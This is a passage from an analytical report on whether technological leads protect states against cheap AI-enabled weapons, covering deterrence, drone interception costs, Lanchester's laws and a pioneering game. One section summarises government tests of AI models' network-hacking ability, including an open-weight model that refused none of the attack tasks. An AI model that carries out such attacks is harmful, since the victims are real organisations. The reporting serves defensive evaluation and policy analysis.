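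Deterrence works only on an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. States have territory, armies and leaders who want to stay in power. Some armed groups also govern territory that a victim can threaten. A lone attacker may expect to die anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle very advanced AI, relies on deterrence only between major powers, and on keeping the technology out of reach for terrorists. It mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Aum attacked even though it had a known leader and property in a country with a capable police force.

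A state also doesn't have to retaliate with the same technology as the attacker. It can punish a drone attack with ordinary bombers, so deterrence is a fairly weak reason to lead in drones.

Stopping others from acquiring a weapon is the only one of the five that works about as well against a lone attacker as against an organisation, provided the weapon needs something scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track advanced AI chips and guard the most capable models against theft, much as they already control fissile material. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Low-end drones are hard to restrict this way because their parts are on general sale.

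A leading power has the most to offer in bargaining when it is far ahead, but that is also when it least wants to stop developing its weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused.

One premise of the argument for staying ahead is that neither retaliation nor a treaty will restrain some of the people who hold cheap weapons. If so, deterrence and bargaining won't work against them, and the argument depends on the other three uses of a lead, especially counters. Whether a lead produces good counters depends heavily on the weapon.

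### Nuclear weapons

Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale who turned to nuclear strategy within days of the bombing of Hiroshima. Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* that the military had so far existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He therefore thought the most urgent task was to ensure that the United States could still retaliate after a surprise attack.

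A country can reach a point where more nuclear weapons don't make its people safer. Suppose 500 bombs are enough to ruin an enemy, and each side would still have 500 after the other struck first. If one side then builds another 5,000, its people are no safer, because the other side's 500 can still reach them. An early Time article on the atomic age used similar figures, arguing that America's ability to outproduce everyone meant nothing if 500 bombs were as decisive as 50,000. The political scientist Robert Jervis later developed the idea in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), arguing that once both sides can retaliate, neither can protect its people by military superiority, and each depends on the other's restraint.

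In response to a book, a critic writing for the Hoover Institution argued that the difference between 2,000 bombs and 6,000 is unimportant only if neither side can destroy the other's bombs and both leave their cities undefended. The point is fair, but nobody has yet built the defence it requires. The United States tried in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to intercept incoming missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues say an impermeable shield proved unfeasible despite heavy investment.

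Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might change this, for example by revealing where submarines and mobile missile launchers are hiding. Such a lead could protect the leader's population in a war, but it would also give the rival a reason to attack before the leader had finished developing it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

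Drones are far less destructive than nuclear weapons, so a lead in them does not become pointless for the same reason. But the major powers that might compete over AI weapons already have nuclear arsenals. Fear of nuclear retaliation protects American cities from a Russian or Chinese attack about as well as anything does, and better drones would add little to that protection. They could matter much more to soldiers and to allies without nuclear weapons.

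### Biological weapons

Learning to make a dangerous pathogen does not teach a country how to cure the disease, and an attacker may choose a different pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that work on cures would lag behind the creation of new threats while the pathogen kept spreading. Many natural viruses still have no cure after decades of research. Designers of vaccines and detectors do need some knowledge of the pathogen they are targeting, but a laboratory can get much of it from small samples.

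AI makes a technological lead less secure. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that some specialised biological models need little computing power. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the calculations used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small group might therefore catch up in this field sooner than in most. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

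Vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks would protect people from many pathogens at once, and a country can have all of them without an offensive biological weapons programme. The United States has had no such programme since President Nixon ended it in 1969. Leading researchers have similarly called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", rather than for their own countries to create them first. These hypothetical organisms would have reversed molecular structures and might evade the immune system.

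### A cheap weapon with no defence

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

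If a physicist discovered how to make a city-destroying weapon from materials such as glass and batteries, secrecy would fail first. The physicist could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation would spread the secret. If a government closed physics departments, students would guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would find the method on their own. Governments could then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities.

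A lead would offer almost no protection here. Even if the United States had these bombs years before anyone else, it could still have no way to shield a city from someone who built one using a battery. The threat of retaliation would not deter what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, so only prevention is left. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to prevent such attacks would require surveillance of everyone, everywhere, in real time, and that in some scenarios it would have to be running before anyone made the discovery.

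He suggests narrower measures for particular dangers. For instance, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. A technological lead might help with this, because the country that finds a danger first has a chance to restrict the equipment before others know why it matters.

Bostrom leaves open whether any such invention exists. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. Today's cheap drones fall well short of that case. Bostrom's threshold is an event as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, and he notes that a weapon that does more damage per incident can meet it even if it is harder to use. One drone kills a few people, and defenders can shoot it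 down or jam it. But Bostrom's case shows that cheapness alone cannot justify staying ahead, because a lead gives no defence against the cheapest and worst weapon imaginable.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how much easier or harder it is to attack successfully than to defend, for a given effort. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can also depend on how much both sides invest, although people often describe it as a fixed property of a weapon. As both sides invest more, it can shift between favouring attack and favouring defence.

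A wall that covers half of a country's border is almost useless, because an attacker can walk around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. So if both sides double their spending, the defender gains more than the attacker does.

Their model of hacking makes the change of direction easy to see. A program contains *N* unknown flaws. The attacker looks for flaws to exploit, and the defender looks for flaws to repair. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker spends *A* units and the defender *D*, neither more than *N*, the attacker can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has missed:

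usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws in the program, the formula gives these results.

| Attacker's effort | Usable flaws if the defender matches it | Usable flaws if the defender spends twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two are searching a large space and rarely find the same flaws. Beyond five units it helps the defender, who by then has repaired so many flaws that few are left to find. The right-hand column shows the effect of a lead, where the defender puts in twice as much effort as the attacker. This hardly helps at the lowest level of effort, but at five units it removes the threat completely.

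In practice, programmers keep adding new flaws to software. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that two sides using similar automated tools will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

Missile defence probably never reaches the stage where increased spending by both sides favours the defender. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average one missile gets through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. For the defender to benefit from the build-up, it would need enough interceptors to block every path through the sky, and interceptors packed that closely would get in each other's way.

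Garfinkel and Dafoe then consider a drone swarm attacking a single target, such as an aircraft carrier. Larger swarms should help the attacker at first. But defending drones can hover in place, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn, so they might eventually saturate the air around the ship in a way that missiles cannot. They call this "plausible but far from certain". Their analysis assumes that the main defence against a swarm is another swarm, and they accept that the result matters less if guns or other weapons provide most of the defence.

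Recent wars look more like the early stage, in which growing numbers favour the attacker. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* (2025) describes Russian and Iranian attacks that overwhelmed even advanced air defences with many drones at once. These attacks don't show that drones favour attackers in general. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, complain that most writers on new military technology have assumed, without checking, that it favours attackers.

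Even if the balance shifts toward defense, defending drones can surround a ship much more easily than a country. To protect a whole population this way, a government would need enough drones over every town, while an attacker could look for a town that had none. Heavy investment may therefore make bases and power stations safe long before it does much to protect the wider population.

### Reaching dangerous capabilities first

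Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why a rich developer can stay ahead even as the technology becomes cheap. Training an AI model takes a lot of computing power, but the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling as chips and methods improve. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Cheaper AI performance has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more performance for the same money. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level. A large developer reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and finally an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer has a better model.

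The image figures give an idea of how long the wait might be. A fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years means that costs fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. If that continued, and if everyone had the same methods, then

head start in years = log(*R*) / log(3.8)

where *R* is how many times more the leader spends than the follower. A leader that spends ten times as much is ahead by about 21 months, and one that spends a hundred times as much by about three and a half years. Money buys time at a poor rate, since each further 21 months costs ten times as much as the last.

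Pilz and colleagues want developers and governments to use the interval for defence. A developer could use its best model to look for weaknesses in important software and have them fixed before weaker models in other hands can find them. It could also warn the government about what is coming. They add that developers may lose part of the interval if they don't notice every dangerous ability in a new model before releasing it.

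A technological lead shrinks when performance on a task nears a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader can hardly improve and everybody else catches up. If recognising a vehicle from a drone turns out to be similar, a lead in that skill will not last. In direct contests, however, a small edge can make a large difference, as it does for a trader who is slightly faster than the rest of the market. The same may be true of air combat.

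The largest exception is that followers may not have to train a model themselves. Someone may steal one, or a developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. When weights are published, the interval depends on when the best-funded developer willing to publish catches up, even if the eventual user has little money.

### The head start with Claude Mythos

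Hacking provides a recent test. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, and included up to $100 million in credits for using it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working method of attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

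Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Some of that increase may only reflect higher spending on the search. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that several AI tools had already examined. But the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos and similar models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

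Defenders therefore made useful repairs, though nobody can count the attacks those repairs prevented. They also protected people well beyond the United States. Unlike an interceptor over an American base, a repair to widely used software helps everyone who installs it, including people in rival states.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs published and restricted AI models through the same hacking tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the published models four to seven months behind the restricted ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

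The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the published model less useful to hackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. A version without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only a small part of the improvement Moonshot had made in about three months. These figures compare only Moonshot's models, so they cannot show how close any of them came to Mythos.

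AISI has since made that comparison in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It found that Kimi, a published Chinese model, matched Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, at attacking simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into.

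Epoch AI rates Mythos 5 as modestly stronger than Mythos Preview. Hacking ability roughly like that which Anthropic restricted in April was therefore available to anyone about seven months later. An American order in June barred foreign nationals from using Mythos, but it made little difference because it could not stop a foreign company from building an equivalent. Meanwhile, the leading developers kept advancing, much as Pilz and colleagues would expect. Two newer OpenAI models have completed AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could do.

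Whether seven months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can install fixes. A web browser that updates itself can be safe within days. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the software in power grids and water systems often goes without fixes for years, sometimes decades, because the equipment cannot stop running or its maker has gone out of business. The operator of such a system could have learned of a flaw in April and still been unable to fix it by November.

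## How large a lead must be to offset cheap numbers

A defender can have far better weapons than the attacker and still run out of them first. The American Patriot missile can shoot down a Shahed drone but costs about a hundred times as much, so a country that fires Patriots at drones all year may have none left for more dangerous attacks. How much better must a major power's weapons be when its opponent can field many more?

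### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia independently worked out how numbers trade off against quality in battle. Suppose *A* costly units fight *B* cheap ones. Each costly unit can destroy *a* cheap units an hour, and each cheap unit can destroy *b* costly ones. If every unit can fire at every other, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

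costly units lost per hour = *b* × *B*

cheap units lost per hour = *a* × *A*

When *A* falls by a small amount, *A*² falls by 2*A* times that amount. So *A*² falls by 2*A* × *bB* per hour, and *B*² falls by 2*B* × *aA*. Multiply the first by *a* and the second by *b*, and both come to 2*abAB*. The quantities *aA*² and *bB*² therefore shrink at the same rate, and the gap between them stays the same throughout the battle. Whichever side starts with the larger quantity will have units left when the other has none. This is the square law:

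fighting strength = effectiveness × number²

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with.

The linear law applies when units fight one against one and the rest wait their turn. Over many duels, the costly side loses *b* units for every *a* that the cheap side loses. Each time that happens, *aA* and *bB* both fall by *ab*, so now it is the gap between *aA* and *bB* that stays the same:

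fighting strength = effectiveness × number

The same law applies to unaimed fire into an area, where a larger force fires more shots but also takes more hits because it fills more of the area.

Suppose each side spends $10 million, one on units that cost $100,000 each and the other on units that cost $10,000 each. Then 100 costly units face 1,000 cheap ones. Under the linear law, each costly unit must be 10 times as effective as a cheap one for an even fight. Under the square law, it must be 100 times as effective, because 100 × 100² equals 1,000².

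| Price gap, with equal budgets | Edge needed under the linear law | Edge needed under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4.7 to 1 | 4.7 times | 22 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

However, major powers rarely face an opponent with an equal budget. If the side with the more expensive weapons spends *k* times as much as the other, the price gap to look up in the table is the actual gap divided by *k*. A state that outspends a militia ten to one can field just as many units despite a tenfold price gap, so its units need only be as good as the militia's.

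### Jets against drones

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to autonomous aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes one of its examples, in which 300 autonomous jets fight 950 simpler drones and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under the square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so they win with about 300 left. Under the linear law, the jets would win with about 194 left.

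The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs were enough to offset it. The RAND team suggests that nine-to-one is about the largest edge anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent. It also estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. With equal budgets, each J-20 would face 4.7 robotic fighters, and under the square law it would need to be 22 times as effective to offset them, well above nine.

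That conclusion depends heavily on the ceiling of nine. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis of an air war with China in which the American advantage was 27 to 1. An advantage that large would offset a 4.7-to-1 price gap even under the square law. China still came out ahead in RAND's analysis because it had enough aircraft, and the article concludes that buying more F-22s would have been the wrong response.

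### Which law fits drones

The square law needs open space, long-range weapons and units that can quickly find a new target. Two swarms of armed, reusable drones in a clear sky might come close to meeting these conditions. Jamming, buildings and short-range weapons all reduce the number of drones that can fight at once, so the linear law fits the battle better. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire, and the linear law to hand-to-hand fighting and indirect fire.

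Most drones in today's wars fit neither version of Lanchester's model well, because they fly once and explode. Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that they behave like salvos of missiles, whereas Lanchester described a continuous stream of bullets and shells. A Shahed heading for a power station does not shoot at the interceptor chasing it. The defender cares about how many drones get through and what it costs to stop the rest.

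Simulations of drone swarms suggest that a small technical shortfall can matter more than either law implies. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), the defending drones need a minimum weapon range. Below it, the attacking swarm behaves as if it were 10 to 100 times larger, and the number of defenders needed rises in proportion. But such models can easily mislead. In a simple model described in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), far fewer than 50 defenders appeared able to stop 50 attackers that had longer-range weapons. That model let destroyed defenders keep repelling attackers, an error the paper calls "ghost herding". In two corrected versions, about 52 and 65 defenders were needed.

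Real battles give the laws only modest support. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted the equations to daily records from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. Some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5, which would put the edge needed to offset a tenfold price gap at about 32. Robert Helmbold also studied historical battles and found that the ratio of forces is a poor guide to who wins. The laws help explain why numbers matter so much, but they are too unreliable for deciding how many jets to buy.

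### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is easier to measure than effectiveness:

cost-exchange ratio = interceptor price × shots per kill / attacker's price

When the ratio is above 1, the defender spends more to stop each weapon than the attacker spent on it. If an interceptor hits half the time and the defender fires one at a time, each kill takes two shots on average.

A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to EurAsian Times. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram their targets or explode beside them, cost about $1,000 (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). The table compares both with a drone that costs $35,000, the price of LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed. The table's shots-per-kill figures are assumptions.

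| Interceptor | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1 | $4 million | 114 |
| Patriot | 2 | $8 million | 229 |
| Interceptor drone | 1 | $1,000 | 0.03 |
| Interceptor drone | 5 | $5,000 | 0.14 |

A defender could miss with 34 of every 35 interceptor drones and still break even on cost. The calculation leaves out radars, crews and interceptors stationed where no attack comes, so the true figures are worse for the defender. Even so, the difference between the two interceptors is very large, and it has little to do with which is more advanced.

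Faster drones leave defenders fewer weapons to choose from. Russia's jet-powered Shaheds fly at up to 650 km/h, and stopping one costs from $2,000 to $4 million depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*. The charity argues that only cheap interceptor drones can keep air defence affordable. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026), the jets also lack the low price that was the older model's main advantage for Russia, and the contest is draining both countries' budgets.

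An interceptor can be worth its price even if it costs far more than the drone it stops, because the defender should compare that price with the damage prevented. If a drone would do $20 million of damage to a power station, spending $4 million to stop it is sensible.

That reasoning only works while the defender can buy another missile. When production is slow, firing a Patriot at a drone can leave none to stop a later ballistic missile, and the damage from that missile matters more than the Patriot's price. Interceptor drones cannot stop ballistic missiles, so a country that uses up its best missiles on cheap targets may be unable to replace them for months, however much it spends.

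### Saturation

A defence is saturated when more weapons arrive at once than it can engage. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and researcher, built this into a model of missile battles between ships. As Davis explains, Hughes had set out to show that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships, and found the opposite. In his model:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable a ship

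If defenders can stop eight missiles and two hits disable a ship, an attack with ten missiles disables one ship and an attack with twenty disables six. A weaker force that spreads out and fires first can therefore destroy a stronger one.

The same thing happens in the air defense of a city. Suppose the defenders have 100 interceptors ready, each with a 90% chance of hitting its target, and no time to reload.

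| Drones arriving together | Drones stopped, on average | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (two interceptors for each) | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 200 | 90 | 110 |

Increasing an attack from 100 drones to 200 multiplies the number that get through by eleven. Against 200, better accuracy hardly helps, since even perfect interceptors would stop only 100 of them. The defender needs more interceptors, or ones it can prepare and launch faster.

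An attacker can also overwhelm a defence with speed. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun teams from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A team may then have time to fire at only one drone instead of several.

Saturation makes weekly averages a little misleading. A defence that stops 90% of drones spread over seven nights could do much worse if the attacker launched them all in one night.

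### What happened over Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, both attack and defence have changed within months. Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025, then recovered from 80.2% in December to 90% in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). The recovery about halved the share of weapons getting through, but doubling the number of launches would have cancelled the gain.

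Interceptor drones were part of the improvement. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they flew nearly 55% more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, and its attacks declined noticeably afterwards.

Then Russia turned to jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began stopping a smaller share of incoming drones. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to see this coming. In late September, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Ukraine was shooting down just over half of the jet drones. Three days later, the air force announced a record of 84%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed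 drones* (2026). The first figure is presumably an average and the second an unusually good result.

By late November, Ukraine was shooting down 77% of jet drones and 91% of other drones, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). About 255 jets got past the defences that week, against roughly 70 other drones. UNN's *Генштаб повідомив, скільки над Україною вдалося збити російських повітряних цілей протягом тижня* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,900 launches. These figures imply that jets made up about 60% of the launches and nearly 80% of the drones that got through. In December, *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) put the interception rate for jets at around 80% and credited fighter aircraft as well as new Ukrainian technology.

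All these rates come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to make their defences look good, and some include drones that jamming threw off course. But the pattern is believable, partly because the officials also reported poor results. Ukraine took about half a year to start stopping most jet drones after Russia began using them in large numbers.

Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles is much weaker than its defence against cheap drones. From September to November, it stopped only 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8%, and roughly 300 got through, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). In October alone, it stopped 2,688 jet Shaheds and 11 Iskander-M and KN-23 ballistic missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets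 in October* (2026). Shortages of air defence missiles leave cities exposed, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine. The country can now produce its own defences against cheap drones, but to stop ballistic missiles it still depends on a few expensive interceptors that its allies make slowly.

The clearest evidence from the Iran war concerns cost. Livingstone writes that the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days, and then asked Ukraine for help with cheap interceptors. Ukraine was making these for $1,000 each, and the United States was short of them despite its long technological lead over Iran. A billion dollars buys 250 Patriot missiles. If each stopped one $35,000 drone, the attacker would have lost less than $9 million of equipment.

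### Does quantity now beat quality?

Burdette and the other RAND authors think AI makes quantity more valuable. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall, partly because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. An autonomous aircraft needs no pilot, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The larger force might then also be the cheaper one. They advise the American military to look for ways to use AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

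Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) were more sceptical in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They argued that since the 1960s air warfare has been so lethal that success depends on finding the enemy while staying hidden. They thought drones had not changed this, because jamming and air defences can stop them and because they need expensive supporting equipment and skilled people to be effective. They tested the argument on wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which commentators had described as proof of a drone revolution, and found that air defences, electronic warfare and skill still mattered a great deal.

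The finding that air defences can shoot drones down is based only on large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms, fly for many hours and return to be used again. Losing a dozen of these is serious for an air force, but Russia expects to lose every Shahed it launches. A defender can shoot down 90% of cheap drones and still suffer badly, so the finding no longer shows that air defences offer enough protection.

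The two positions overlap, since hiding is also central to the RAND report. ScienceBlog describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy. Even with extra computing power, it may not be possible to combine data from many sensors into one reliable picture in time. Large numbers of cheap drones help with this kind of hiding. The Ukrainian ministry's October total includes a single category of 4,455 older Shaheds, lighter Gerbera drones and Parodiya decoys, and every decoy that draws an interceptor makes the next real drone harder to stop.

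Calcara and colleagues were also right that drones do not make weak states equal to strong ones. Russia's advantage comes from factories that few countries could match. Zoria reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

### Cheaper counters or finer machines

With a fixed budget, halving the price of a weapon doubles the number a state can buy. Under the linear law, this doubles the force's strength, just as doubling each weapon's effectiveness would. Under the square law, it quadruples strength, while doubling effectiveness still only doubles it. So a lead in making adequate weapons cheaply is at least as good as an equal lead in making better ones, and often better.

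Larger numbers don't help if a weapon falls below the minimum performance needed to do its job. Interceptors that can't catch a jet are useless against it, however cheap or numerous they are. Ukraine therefore had to improve its interceptors before building more of them would help. Once a new design works, the main difficulty is production. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said in September that designing interceptors to match the jets was possible and that the major hurdle was producing them affordably at scale, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026).

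A state has an advantage if it can quickly design an adequate counter and make thousands of copies before the attacker changes its weapon again. A major power can also field large numbers of cheap weapons itself. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large quantities of "good enough" drones could help the United States defeat a major power with larger forces.

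Rivals copy cheap weapons quickly, so a lead in them does not last long by itself. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that drones had given neither Russia nor Ukraine a decisive edge, although Ukraine could not fully match Russia's more specialised military drones. So far, no cheap weapon can replace advanced interceptors such as the Patriot against ballistic missiles. A state that gave up its Patriots for interceptor drones would be protected against drones, the weapon it faces most often, but exposed to ballistic missiles, which do far more damage per hit.

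A major power needs a much smaller lead against the small groups that first inspired the argument for staying ahead. A militia that spends $1 million on Shahed-type drones gets about 28 of them. Shooting down every one with a Patriot missile would cost the United States $112 million. It could afford that many times a year, provided the missiles were in the right place. It could not afford to do the same against Russia, which launched more than 1,900 drones in one week.

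## Whether expected spread makes pioneering more or less attractive

Pioneering means developing a new kind of weapon first rather than waiting to copy someone else's. A government that expects quick copying has less reason to pioneer, because its lead will be short. But quick copying may also give it more reason to pioneer, because the weapon will soon reach people who might use it against the government's own towns, and whoever has worked on it longest will probably know most about stopping it.

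Ganascia, Tessier and Powers meant the second effect when they wrote that cheap weapons would give major powers an incentive to keep a technological lead. The signatories of the 2015 letter worried instead that a power that pioneers a weapon also hastens its spread. The acceleration is the number of years by which pioneering brings that spread forward.

### Two powers and four outcomes

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Two powers each decide, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to pioneer an AI weapon. If neither does, the weapon emerges later from civilian technology anyway. That outcome counts as 0 for both, and every other payoff is a gain or loss relative to it.

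Being the only power with the weapon is worth 30 to its holder and costs the rival 30. Any power that pioneers also learns how to defend against the weapon, which is worth 15, and pays 10 for development. Each year of acceleration costs both powers 20, because armed groups can attack both populations that much sooner. If *A* is the acceleration in years, a power that pioneers alone gets

30 + 15 − 10 − 20*A* = 35 − 20*A*

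If both powers pioneer, neither has a sole lead, and each gets 5 − 20*A*. A power that abstains while its rival pioneers gets −30 − 20*A*.

| | Rival pioneers | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 5 − 20*A* | 35 − 20*A* |
| Abstain | −30 − 20*A* | 0 |

A power that expects its rival to pioneer should pioneer too. The acceleration will happen either way, so 20*A* appears in both payoffs, and pioneering is better by 35. If it expects its rival to abstain, pioneering yields 35 − 20*A* and abstaining yields 0, so pioneering is better only when *A* is below 1.75 years. The two powers are better off both pioneering than both abstaining only when 5 − 20*A* is above 0, which requires *A* to be below 0.25 years.

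| Acceleration | Pioneer alone | Both pioneer | Abstain while rival pioneers | Neither pioneers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 33 | 3 | −32 | 0 |
| 1 year | 15 | −15 | −50 | 0 |
| 3 years | −25 | −55 | −90 | 0 |

Below 0.25 years, both powers prefer to pioneer, even if a promise of mutual restraint would be perfectly reliable, because the weapon will arrive at about the same time anyway and they would rather have the defences.

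Between 0.25 and 1.75 years, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by pioneering, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Sam Wallace invoked this game in 2015, and people still often assume it fits. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, casts the reader as a defence minister whose best outcome is to press ahead with autonomous weapons while the rival holds back. That stipulation makes the scenario a prisoner's dilemma, and it amounts to assuming that acceleration does fairly little harm to the minister's own country.

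Above 1.75 years, the powers are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each abstains if it is sure the other will, but still pioneers if it expects the other to. Two powers that would both prefer restraint can therefore end up racing out of mistrust. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma in 1978 both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt.

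### The dispute over acceleration

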